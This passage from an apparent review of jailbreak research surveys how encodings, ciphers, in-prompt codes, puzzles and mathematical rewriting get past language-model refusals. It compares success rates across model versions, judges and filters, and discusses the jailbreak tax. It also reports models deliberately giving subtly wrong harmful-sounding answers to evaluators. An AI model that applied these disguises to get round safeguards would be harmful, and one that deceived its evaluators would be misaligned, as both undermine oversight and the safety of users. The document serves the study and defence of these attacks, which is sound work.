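This decline looks much gentler than the one Shen and colleagues found, mainly because Takemoto gave each question 24 chances. The success rate also includes questions the model would have answered anyway. On the November snapshot, asking the plain question up to 25 times succeeded for 34.4% of the questions, so the whole set of prompts added only about 17 percentage points. Attacks that had nearly stopped working on one company's models could still work on another's. When Takemoto tried 50 requests for help with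 harmful acts, the prompts succeeded on 8% with GPT-3.5 and 2% with GPT-4, but on 58% with Google's Gemini Pro.

Takemoto compared these prompts with an automated attack that has no fixed text. The program prompts the target model to reword a question more gently, sends the new version, checks the answer and tries again if the attempt failed, up to 25 times. For the imaginary model that refuses questions about the weather, "Will it rain tomorrow?" might become "Would tomorrow be a good day for a picnic?" The attack succeeded on more than 80% of the questions with all three snapshots. On the November snapshot, successful attacks took about four tries on average.

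The two methods had nearly the same number of tries, so that doesn't explain the difference. The program wrote new prompts for each snapshot, while the hand-written ones dated from before the update. However, repeated rewording can change a question's meaning. For example, a request for a weather forecast could become a question about whether tomorrow suits a picnic, and the answer would be less informative. Takemoto acknowledges this risk and restarts the rewording from several versions of the original to limit it, but some of the 80% may be answers to milder questions.

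### Encodings before and after an update

The best evidence on encodings over time comes from Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*. They tested 17 attacks on eight models with 160 questions, and repeated the tests that needed no access to a model's internals every two weeks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Four of the attacks hide or alter the wording of the request:

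- Base64 on its own
- a combination of Base64 with instructions about how to begin and style the answer
- translation into Zulu
- DrAttack, which breaks a request into fragments and replaces some words with synonyms

On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched requests for "GPT-3.5" from the June 2023 snapshot to a new one, labelled 0125. Every attack then became less successful except PAIR, in which one language model rewrites a prompt according to how well the last version did. Role-play prompts and most of the four attacks on wording largely stopped working. TAP, which explores several rewrites at once, and GPTFuzz, which makes random changes to existing jailbreaks, stayed fairly stable.

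Over the same period, the name "GPT-4" kept referring to the same snapshot. Chu and colleagues found that results for that model barely changed, with only small declines for Base64 and a role-play prompt called Dev Mode v2. This contrast is good evidence that the change of snapshot ended the attacks on GPT-3.5, because publicity or time alone should have caused a similar drop on GPT-4.

The result is limited evidence about Base64, because its success rate had little room to fall. In the study's main results, Base64 succeeded on only 14% of the questions with GPT-3.5, compared with 79% for Zulu.

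### How a disguise can do worse than none

Across all eight models, Base64 succeeded on an average of 12% of the questions, compared with 41% for the same questions without a disguise.

| Model | Plain | Base64 | Zulu | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52% | 15% | 18% | 99% |
| PaLM 2 | 47% | 1% | 1% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 14% | 79% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 11% | 8% | 13% |
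| Llama 3 | 39% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 1% | 21% | 0% |

Many of the 160 questions concerned things that companies' policies restrict, but models usually answer such questions. Without any jailbreak, the models answered 86% of the questions about political activities and 8% of those about terrorism. If a model would have answered a question anyway, encoding it can only make the model less likely to answer.

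Suppose a model answers 41% of questions in plain English. It can decode only 20% of them in Base64, but it answers 60% of those it decodes. The disguise has made the model more willing to answer, yet the overall success rate is

0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, or 12%.

The gain in willingness is much smaller than the loss from unreadable questions. GPT-4, which could read Base64 well, was the only model in the study on which Base64 worked better than the plain question. Without GPT-4, the average for Base64 would be about 6%.

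A disguised question can also do worse than a plain one because the model reacts to the disguise's form. Llama 3 could easily read AIM, which is in ordinary English, but it answered none of the questions inside it and 39% of them without it. Takemoto found a smaller drop with the hand-written prompts, which succeeded on 35.4% of questions with GPT-4, compared with 46.9% for plain questions, and on 45.6% with Gemini Pro, compared with 55.9%. He suggests that many of the prompts had been written for GPT-3.5.

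A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that anyone fixed a weakness, because the model may never have been able to read the disguise. Comparing the rate with that of plain questions helps, and can also reconcile results that seem to conflict. Chu and colleagues found that AIM succeeded on 62% of questions with GPT-4, while Chen and colleagues reported 31% for what was apparently the same snapshot. But plain questions succeeded 38% of the time in the first study and 5% in the second, so AIM added 24 and 26 percentage points, respectively.

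The same check only partly settles a disagreement about Base64. In the translation study described earlier, Yong and colleagues found that Base64 worked on only 0.19% of requests to GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, while Chu and colleagues measured 49%. GPT-4 almost always refused Yong's requests in plain English. On Chu's mixed set of questions, Base64 raised the success rate by 11 points over plain English, so most of the 49% probably came from questions GPT-4 would have answered anyway. The remaining gap may come from differences in the judges or in the instructions around the encoded text.

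Chu and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which counted a reply as a successful jailbreak only if it did more than restate or translate the question, answered the question, and contained some of the requested content. The judge agreed with human labels on 94.8% of 640 replies, compared with 75.6% for a search for refusal phrases. Replies that merely decoded the question are therefore unlikely to have inflated the results for encodings.

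The three Llama models also show that newer models aren't always better at resisting a disguise. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, the rate for Base64 fell from 11% to 1%, but the rate for Zulu rose from 8% to 21%, and the rate for the combination that includes Base64 rose from 6% to 21%. All of these rates are lower than the rates for the plain questions, so none of these disguises was useful on the whole set. But the increases are what one would expect if the newer models understood Zulu and complicated instructions better and their safety training hadn't fully kept up.

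### A reported fix for a code disguise

One code disguise shows how hard it can be to confirm a fix. In early 2023, Kang and colleagues split requests into pieces of text and had OpenAI's models join them as a program would. A few months later, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried the method again in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT joined the pieces and wrote out the complete request, then recognised it as harmful and declined to continue.

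The researchers believe that OpenAI had probably fixed the weakness in an update after Kang's paper appeared. This is plausible, especially since OpenAI had blocked many of the paper's exact prompts. But they mainly tested the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, which came out after the original experiments and may instead have been better at recognising harm in a sentence it had just assembled. They also give only one example of the failure, which can't show how often the method still worked. In the same tests, newer role-play prompts from the internet still made the model produce abusive replies.

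### Static attacks on Claude in 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study mentioned earlier for its panel of judges, is the largest recent test of old disguises. Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used four families of attack to test three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests.

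| Attack | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | Six fixed transformations of each request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion | A model rewrites the request once, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated refinement (PAIR) | A model rewrites the request after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search (TAP) | A model tries several rewrites and develops the best | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

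The refinement attack covered only some of the requests, so its figures are less reliable than the others. The static attacks succeeded 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 times in 46,956 on Fable 5.

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Each static attempt was one prompt, and each request received six of them. A tree search could send many prompts but counted as one attempt. We can make the comparison fairer by asking how many different requests the static attacks could have broken. Even if every success involved a different request, the share would be at most

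80 ÷ 7,826 ≈ 1.0% on Opus 4.8, and 17 ÷ 7,826 ≈ 0.2% on Fable 5.

Tree search broke 8.5% of the same requests on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5, so the gap is still at least eightfold on Opus 4.8 and more than twentyfold on Fable 5.

Only some of Franco's six static transformations are encodings: Base64, character ciphers and splitting the request into pieces. The others are a role-play template, an encyclopedia-style framing and a set of example exchanges. The published totals combine all six, so they don't show which ones produced the 80 successes. But each transformation was used once on each request, so even if all 80 came from Base64, it would have succeeded only about 1% of the time.

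#### The panel of judges

Franco's system checked for successes in two stages. During an attack, a fast automated scorer picked out replies that looked harmful. The five-model panel then rated those replies, and a reply counted as a success only if at least four members rated it harmful. The members were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max.

The panel confirmed only about 54% of the tree-search successes that the scorer had flagged on Opus 4.8, and 15.5% of those from repeated refinement. Gemini was the strictest judge, rating 20% of all the flagged replies harmful, while the other four each rated between 58% and 67% harmful. Since Gemini usually voted no, a reply generally needed the votes of all four other judges to be confirmed.

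Absolute success rates depend heavily on how many panel votes are needed to count an attack as successful. For tree search and persuasion together, the rate on Opus 4.8 was 10.4% if one vote was enough, 5.8% with four votes and 1.4% if the panel had to be unanimous. Fable 5 did best at every threshold. Opus 4.8 did better than Fable 5.1 when at least three votes were required, but worse when one or two were enough.

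A panel reviews only the replies that the scorer passes on, so it can correct false alarms but not missed successes. This matters particularly for encodings, because a model may answer in code, and the scorer wouldn't have passed on a reply it couldn't read. Franco therefore describes the published rates as lower bounds. He also read a small sample of the confirmed replies from Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth began with a refusal or a warning and then gave the harmful content. Nobody has checked the absolute rates against a large set of human labels.

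#### What limits the comparison

Attacks may have succeeded less often against Fable 5 partly because it replied less often. It gave a non-empty reply to 56% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree-search attempts that received a reply, the success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Fable 5 still resisted persuasion better after this adjustment. Franco gives no similar breakdown for the static attacks, so we don't know whether the difference between 0.04% and 0.17% has the same cause.

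The study also has no older model for comparison, so it can't rule out that some of the prompts would have done badly on any model. If the same prompts had worked on a 2023 model under the same judges, the near-zero rates would be clear evidence of decline. Franco's conclusion that modern safety training has largely fixed these weaknesses is reasonable given the earlier studies, but his experiment doesn't establish it. He tested the models through an API, without the extra safeguards that a finished product might add. Those safeguards should lower the success rates further.

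Static attacks weren't tested on Fable 5.1, so it isn't safe to assume that it resists old disguises as well as Fable 5 did. Persuasion worked on 0.42% of requests with Fable 5 and 7.63% with Fable 5.1, so the newer model seems less robust to at least one kind of attack. The two persuasion tests used different attacking models, so Franco trusts the direction of the change more than its size. Static attacks don't depend on an attacking model, and running them on Fable 5.1 would have given a cleaner comparison.

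Some evidence also suggests that ciphers can still be useful against strong models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which involve ciphers. Most of the 28 come from experienced red teamers attacking deployed safeguards.

### Other developers and downloaded models

Published attacks have also tended to weaken across successive versions of Meta's downloadable Llama models. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published methods on eight GPT models and four Llama models, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was concrete and complete and matched the original request. Within each family, newer models were generally less vulnerable. But smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones because they lost track of complicated instructions and gave irrelevant or incoherent answers.

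Results for Base64 on downloadable models also depend on how well the model can decode it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that Base64 had a limited effect on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models. About 18% to 21% of the replies scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, which is a fairly low bar. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model couldn't decode Base64, which probably explains why Base64 did so badly on Llama 3.1 in Chu and colleagues' study. None of the models could decode ROT13.

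More elaborate disguises have kept working longer on this Llama model. In the filter study described earlier, CodeChameleon still succeeded against the model 38% of the time in 2025, a year after the attack was published. PromptGuard would have stopped it, so the attack could work only if the person running the model had not installed such a filter.

A company can move all its customers to a new snapshot of a model it hosts overnight, but people who download a model decide for themselves whether to replace it. A disguise that worked on Llama 2 in 2023 will still work on an unchanged copy today. Updating the model family only changes how many people still use a vulnerable version.

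### Dating a failure

A test on snapshots can only place the failure of an attack within an interval. If someone published the attack at time t₀, it last worked in a test at t₁ and first failed at t₂, then

t₁ − t₀ ≤ lifetime ≤ t₂ − t₀.

If a role-play prompt posted on 1 March 2023 worked on the GPT-3.5 snapshot of 13 June and failed on the 6 November snapshot, it lasted between 104 and 250 days. The 146 days of uncertainty are the gap between the snapshots. Testing every two weeks, as Chu and colleagues did, narrows the interval a great deal, but only for researchers who begin before the attack fails.

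How long a disguise works also depends on the model version. Shen and colleagues found that most popular prompts failed on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. Developers who requested "GPT-3.5" by its general name kept receiving the June snapshot until 16 February 2024. The same prompt could therefore stop working in November for a developer who chose the newest snapshot and three months later for one who used the general name. These dates may not apply to the ChatGPT website, which has its own safeguards.

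Researchers must also decide what counts as failure. AIM's answer rate on GPT-4 had fallen from 78% to 31% by June 2023, but an attacker with several questions to ask would still have found it useful. AIM had already failed by then if the threshold is 50%, but was still working if the threshold is 10%.

Online popularity is an even less reliable guide to whether a prompt still works. Shen and colleagues identified five prompts that had success rates of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for more than 240 days. That figure measures how long the text was available, and a prompt can stay on a website long after a developer has blocked it. Piet and colleagues used JailbreakChat's votes as a sign of each prompt's success over time, since users could change their votes. But users had little reason to return and withdraw a vote when a prompt stopped working.

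A jailbreak can also keep its name while its text changes. Shen and colleagues found 28 user accounts that had kept improving their jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, producing nine prompts each on average. If a user revises a prompt after every model update but keeps its title, a series of short-lived attacks may look like one long-lived attack.

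## Does blocking one disguise fix the weakness behind it?

Blocking one disguise usually doesn't fix the weakness behind it. A developer can train a model to refuse Base64 requests, but an attacker can switch to one of an enormous number of other disguises. This is the main objection to calling disguised jailbreaks brittle. Old static attacks now succeed close to 0% of the time on some models, but the mismatched generalization they relied on can remain and let a new disguise through.

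### How many ciphers are there?

A Caesar cipher moves every letter the same number of places, so only 25 of them change anything, and a developer can list them all. A general letter substitution lets each letter stand for any other. There are 26 choices for A, 25 left for B, 24 for C and so on, which gives

26! = 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ ciphers.

A program that added a billion letter-substitution ciphers to a blocklist every second would need about 13 billion years to add them all. There are too many to list even if we count only those that leave most letters unchanged. Swapping A with O and E with I turns "Will it rain tomorrow?" into "Well et roen tamarraw?", and 134,550 ciphers change exactly four letters of the alphabet, as this one does. About 23 billion change exactly eight. These counts leave out digits, punctuation and codes that replace letters with numbers.

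Rivasseau (2026) argues in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* that the 26! figure makes it impossible to train a safeguard classifier on harmful requests in every cipher. He expects an enciphered request to pass because classifiers generally let unfamiliar text through. In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways*, Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument that covers paraphrases, translations and every other way of expressing a request. An attacker needs only one version that the safeguard misjudges.

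Defenders can't list every possible key, but other defences may still work. Codebreakers have solved letter substitutions without a list of keys since the ninth century, by counting how often each letter occurs. In theory, about 28 letters of English text are enough to work out the key. An attacker who invents a cipher must also explain it to the model, so the key is usually in the prompt, where a defender can read it.

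A defender can train a model or classifier on some ciphers and rely on it to generalise to the rest. They can also decode the request before judging it, or judge the answer. A filter can also block any attempt to set up a coded conversation without knowing the code in advance, as Anthropic's does.

### Codes that a model learns during the conversation

Huang, Li and Tang (2025), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, show that a jailbreak can use a cipher missing from the model's pretraining data, which the 2023 CipherChat paper had concluded was impossible. Their attack teaches the model a new code in the prompt. The code is a bijection, a one-to-one mapping, here from letters to other letters or to numbers. A program draws one at random, shows the model some translated passages, and then sends the request in the new code. If the attempt fails, the program draws another code.

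Huang and colleagues ran the models at a setting that largely removes randomness from their replies, so sending the same Base64 prompt twenty times mostly repeats one result. Using twenty random codes gives the attacker twenty different prompts. If a developer blocks one of the codes, the attacker loses only one attempt.

They compared the attack with 11 older encodings, including Base64, ROT13, Morse code and ASCII art. The table gives results for 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

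| Model | Random codes | Tries allowed | Any of 11 older encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 36 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 | 28.1% |

On another set of 50 requests, all the older encodings failed on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while random codes succeeded on 94% of the requests with each model. Extra tries explain some of the gap, since a single random code succeeded less than half as often as the full set of tries. But even a single random code beat the other attacks on most of the models. Human evaluators checked the replies that the automated judge marked as harmful, so false alarms probably explain little of the result.

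The code's difficulty has to suit the model. The smaller models tended to refuse when a code changed only a few letters and produced nonsense when it changed nearly all of them. Codes in between worked best, which fits the capability window described earlier.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a difficult code overloads the model, which has to translate, compose an answer and recognise harm at the same time. They present this as an alternative to mismatched generalization, but their results don't show which explanation is right. A harder code is also less like the text used in safety training, so both explanations predict fewer refusals.

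They also tested the idea that a filter should be as capable as the model it protects. Without a filter, random codes succeeded on 73.8% of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using GPT-4o mini to check inputs and outputs lowered that by 9 percentage points and blocked 12% of harmless requests. Claude 3 Haiku stopped nearly all the attacks, but only by blocking 96% of harmless requests as well. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked its own inputs and outputs, the success rate fell by 10 points and no harmless requests were blocked, but this took three times the computation. Matching the model's capability therefore wasn't enough. The filters received the conversation in code, and filters given a decoded copy might have done better.

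Rivasseau's 2026 experiments extend the finding to newer models, though he reports which attacks worked, not success rates over a standard set of requests. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 produced gibberish when he tried to teach them a letter cipher in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 learned such ciphers and then answered harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only minimally, and GPT-5.5 refused in cipher until he added another known jailbreak. The experiments don't cover the stronger models released since.

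People also keep inventing codes by hand. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* lists bug bounty submissions that turn letters into runes or chess moves, and a cipher from a red-teaming organisation that uses animal names. A blocklist based on the 2023 papers would contain none of these.

### ArtPrompt without the picture

A disguise can also keep working after its apparent main feature is removed. *ArtPrompt* attributes the success of its ASCII-art attack to language models' difficulty in reading shapes made of characters. *The TIP of the Iceberg* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) replaced the ASCII art with other puzzles, such as Morse code, riddles and short programs, and the attack still worked. The paper calls the whole class Task-in-Prompt attacks, in which the model has to solve a small task to find a missing word and then use that word in its answer. In a harmless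 example, a riddle about water falling from clouds might replace the word "rain".

The researchers tested three versions on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests. On GPT-4o, ArtPrompt succeeded on 29% of requests, a Base64 version on 54%, a version that spells the word in the phonetic alphabet (Alpha, Bravo and so on) on 61%, and one that uses Python code on 86%. Plain requests succeeded 3% of the time. These rates reflect several queries per request, and a successful Python attack took 3.7 on average.

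Blocking ASCII art would have stopped only the weakest of the four attacks. Existing filters also missed other disguises. Meta's Llama Guard 3 detected 83% of the attempts using ArtPrompt, the ASCII art attack, but only 7% of the Python ones.

The paper attributes these successes to the embedded task, though its authors acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of decoding from that of the surrounding prompt. Their detailed results partly separate the two, because the easiest version of each puzzle stated the hidden word outright. For one of the requests, stating the word lowered the average success rate on GPT-4o from 37% to 17%, but raised it on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 46% to 51%. Hiding the word evidently mattered for GPT-4o, while the task and its framing were enough for Llama without it.

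### Layers and combinations

In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first used harmless sentences to test whether models could read invented ciphers. Five models decoded about 22% of the text in ciphers the researchers called novel, about the same as in uncommon published ones, and 36% in common ones such as Base64. One of the novel ciphers replaces the real words with other ordinary words, and the prompt includes a glossary.

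They then tried 50 harmful requests, first in a single uncommon or novel cipher and then in two layered ciphers. A later version of the paper includes GPT-5.

| Model | Best single cipher | Best layered pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 8% |

GPT-4o decoded 98% of the requests in its best single cipher and gave harmful answers to 40% of all the requests. In the best layered pair, it decoded 92% and gave harmful answers to 78%. Assuming it had to decode a request to answer it, the share of decoded requests that it answered harmfully rose from 41% (0.40 ÷ 0.98) to 85% (0.78 ÷ 0.92). The second layer therefore seems to have weakened refusal rather than helped the model read the request.

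The rise on GPT-5 is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to four replies out of 50 in the best of twelve layered arrangements, and the average across all twelve was about 2%. The figures for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, are probably too high, because the judge often marked its visible reasoning as unsafe.

Attackers can also combine techniques that aren't ciphers. If a developer has blocked 20 techniques one at a time, attackers can still combine them into 190 pairs or 1,140 groups of three. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) tested three familiar ways of framing a request on gpt-oss-20b. It reported a success rate of 14.3% for one framing alone and 71.4% for all three together.

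Those percentages correspond to one and five of the seven categories of harm in the test, which used only 70 prompts. One pair of framings did as well as all three, so the particular combination seems to matter more than the number of parts. The paper gives a separate result for only one of the three framings, so it is hard to tell whether the model resisted the other two on their own. Wei and colleagues' 2023 experiment remains better evidence that combinations beat single methods.

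A defence can weaken most disguises and still leave the attacker no worse off. In the study of eleven disguises described earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that rewords a prompt several times and takes a vote. More rewording weakened eight of the disguises and lowered the average success rate from 23.5% to 22.0%. But the share of requests that at least one disguise could break rose from 81% to 83%. That rise is only two requests out of 100 and may be chance, but the extra rewording didn't help against an attacker who could choose among the disguises.

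### Requests rewritten as mathematics

*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) compares mathematical encodings that only change a request's appearance with ones that rebuild it. In the first kind, fixed rules cut the request into pieces or scatter symbols through it, leaving most of the wording intact. In the second, a helper model rewrites the request as a problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. A weather question, for example, might ask whether tomorrow belongs to the set of rainy days.

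The fixed rules succeeded 9% to 11% of the time on average on two benchmarks, about the same as plain requests (7% to 10%). The rewritten problems averaged 46% to 56%. The researchers tried the fixed rules on only four of the eight models, so this comparison understates the gap. On those four, the rewritten problems averaged 56% on HarmBench, compared with 11% for the fixed rules.

The paper concludes that safeguards respond to harmful wording and miss the same intent in abstract form. That is plausible, but the two kinds of prompt also differed in length and complexity, and the attack included an instruction to illustrate the rewritten problems with real-world examples. An automated judge scored all the replies, with no human check.

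These rewritten problems are also disguises only in a loose sense, because a model writes each one afresh instead of applying a fixed rule. A developer can recognise a fixed rule after seeing it a few times, but the rewritten problems may share no text except the instructions around them, so a filter would have to identify what each problem is about.

### Does greater capability help the attacker or the defender?

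A disguise may work more or less often on a more capable model, which decodes more disguises but may also be better at recognising a harmful request once it has decoded it. Suppose an older model decodes 20% of coded weather questions and answers 80% of those, so the disguise works 16% of the time. A newer model decodes 90%. The disguise then works 45% of the time if the model answers half of the questions it decodes, but only 9% of the time if it answers a tenth.

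Handa et al. and Huang et al. both argue that the first effect is stronger, and that better models therefore become more vulnerable to harder codes. The evidence from comparisons between models is mixed.

| Comparison | Attack | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters (Goldstein and colleagues) | Number code explained in the prompt | Rises with size |
| Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Huang and colleagues) | Random codes | 82% to 86% |
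| GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o (Huang and colleagues) | Random codes | 64% to 59% |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 (Handa and colleagues) | Best layered pair | 78% to 8% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini (Zhang and colleagues) | Mathematical rewriting, average on HarmBench | 56% to 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash (Zhang and colleagues) | Mathematical rewriting, average on HarmBench | 59% to 62% |

The clearest support for the widening effect comes from weak models that can't read the disguise. When Goldstein and colleagues asked for the capital of France in code, the smallest Llama model kept repeating "World!", the middle one answered "Paris" and the largest replied in a full sentence. Vicuna, an older open model with little safety training, resisted the mathematical problems better than most of the newer models, probably because it was bad at mathematics.

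Once a model can read the disguise, greater capability no longer reliably makes it more vulnerable. In Huang and colleagues' full test, random codes worked less often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini, and less often on Claude 3 Opus than on the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. They also report that attacks had a higher peak success rate on the stronger model in each family, but they based this on 35 requests with six tries each.

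GPT-5's results are the strongest evidence for the narrowing effect. It decoded between 38% and 76% of the harmful requests in Handa and colleagues' five single ciphers and gave no harmful answers. It also answered harmless requests in the same ciphers correctly, so it wasn't refusing everything written in cipher. Rivasseau saw something similar when he let models reason before answering. The models decoded the request into plain English, and the cipher no longer got past their safety training, so he ran his main experiments with reasoning switched off.

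One of the two defences Goldstein and colleagues propose uses the same effect, by making the model always decode a message explicitly before answering. But *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) finds that while reasoning helps models resist simple jailbreaks, it makes them more vulnerable to several layers of ciphers chosen by a program that adapts to the model's replies.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) offers broader evidence for the narrowing effect. It tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target language models and found that attack success fell rapidly once the target became more capable than the attacker. The paper forecasts from this trend that human attackers of fixed skill will succeed less and less often. Because the attackers in the study were models, the trend may not apply to ciphers, which work only if the target can read them.

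The results for the two Gemini models suggest that recognition of disguised requests doesn't improve automatically with capability. Requests disguised as mathematical problems worked slightly more often on Gemini 3 Flash than on the older model. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because their safety training also differs, and in the mathematics study OpenAI's API blocked some biology and weapons requests before they reached GPT-5. Better reading almost directly increases the range of disguises that can work on a model, whereas better recognition seems to depend on what the developer does with the extra ability.

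### What "patched" can mean

A developer who reports that a jailbreak is patched may have blocked a string, a format, a family of disguises or the underlying gap.

| What the developer has fixed | What an attacker can still use | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A string: one exact prompt | The same disguise with small edits | Change a few words |
| A format: any request in Base64 | Other encodings | Put new requests in Base64 |
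| A family: letter substitutions in general | Code, mathematics and other families | Use ciphers missing from the training data |
| The underlying gap | No change of form alone | Keep looking for new forms |

When OpenAI blocked Kang and colleagues' exact prompts, it fixed only those strings. The GPT-3.5 safeguard covered only somewhat more, and typing errors weakened it. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had something closer to fixes for many separate formats, but tests with random codes showed that these fixes didn't cover the whole family of encodings.

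Fixing a family of disguises does seem possible, since the rapid-response filters also blocked most altered versions of the attacks they had learned from. GPT-5's refusals in five uncommon or invented ciphers also suggest this, although its few failures on layered ciphers leave some doubt.

To close the underlying gap, a model would have to refuse a harmful request in any form it can understand. However many disguises fail, another may still work, and one that works is enough to show that the gap remains. None of the models in these studies comes close to closing it. Even GPT-5, which resisted single ciphers well, gave harmful answers to 52% of the JailbreakBench requests when they were rewritten as problems in set theory.

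## Is an answer obtained through a disguise any use?

A disguise that gets past a model's refusal may still produce a wrong answer. The model can make mistakes when it decodes the question, follows the instructions that come with it or, if the disguise requires it, writes its reply in code. An attacker who asks 100 prohibited questions might get 50 answers, of which 30 are correct. The attack success rate is then 50%, but the attacker still has to work out which 30 are right.

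The jailbreak tax is the loss of answer quality that a jailbreak causes in the model it is used on. Suppose the imaginary weather model got 80 of 100 forecasts right before its developer taught it to refuse, and gets 60 right when a cipher makes it answer. The absolute loss is 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. The relative loss is

(80 − 60) ÷ 80 = 25%.

A weaker model that drops from 40 correct forecasts to 20 also loses 20 points, but its relative loss is 50%. Studies usually report the relative loss, but an attacker cares more about the remaining accuracy, which is 60% for the stronger model and 20% for the weaker one.

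### Answers that comply but don't help

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for Scots Gaelic on GPT-4, but got replies that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They built a judge, StrongREJECT, that gives little credit to such replies. A language model decides whether a reply is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

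(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The reply "There will be some weather tomorrow" isn't a refusal, but if it rates 0 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing, it scores only 0.25.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. A search for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average on the same scale, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01.

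Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks were making models less capable, and tested this in two ways where refusals would not affect the results. They put harmful requests inside 37 jailbreaks and sent them to Dolphin, an open model whose makers had trained away its safety behaviour. They also put ordinary exam questions inside the jailbreaks and sent them to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers. They thought unusual encodings were especially damaging, though this was an impression from reading replies.

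The loss was avoidable. Picking the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request gave an average score of at least 0.95 on all three safety-trained models tested.

A convincing answer can also be wrong. According to *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, some leading models answer harmful requests with responses that sound harmful but contain subtle errors. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, gave 154 responses of this kind to several automated judges. StrongREJECT's method counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues' own judge splits a response into steps, checks each step by searching the web, and checks whether their order is workable. It still accepted 42.2%, but nobody had independently confirmed that all 154 responses were wrong.

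They then used this judge to recheck replies that existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 22% to 51% of the replies from each of three benchmarks and none from a fourth. The samples were small, with 49 to 77 replies each, and a rejection shows only that the new judge's verdict differed from the old label.

One remedy is to record more than success or failure. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorts replies into refusals, successes, and answers that are irrelevant, unhelpful or incorrect. For example, if someone asks whether it will rain tomorrow, an essay on how clouds form is irrelevant, "look out of the window" is unhelpful, and "it will be sunny" is incorrect if it then rains.

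An incorrect answer is still a failure of safety training. Accuracy hardly matters for some requests. A threatening message, for example, can do harm even if its facts are wrong. The jailbreak tax matters most when an attacker wants technical instructions that have to work.

### Measuring the loss on harmless questions

Researchers can rarely check whether dangerous instructions would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers, much as the imaginary developer does with the weather. They told some Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, and trained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems so that they seemed to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which triggered the model's existing safety training. To check whether an odd subject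 alone would confuse the model, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions.

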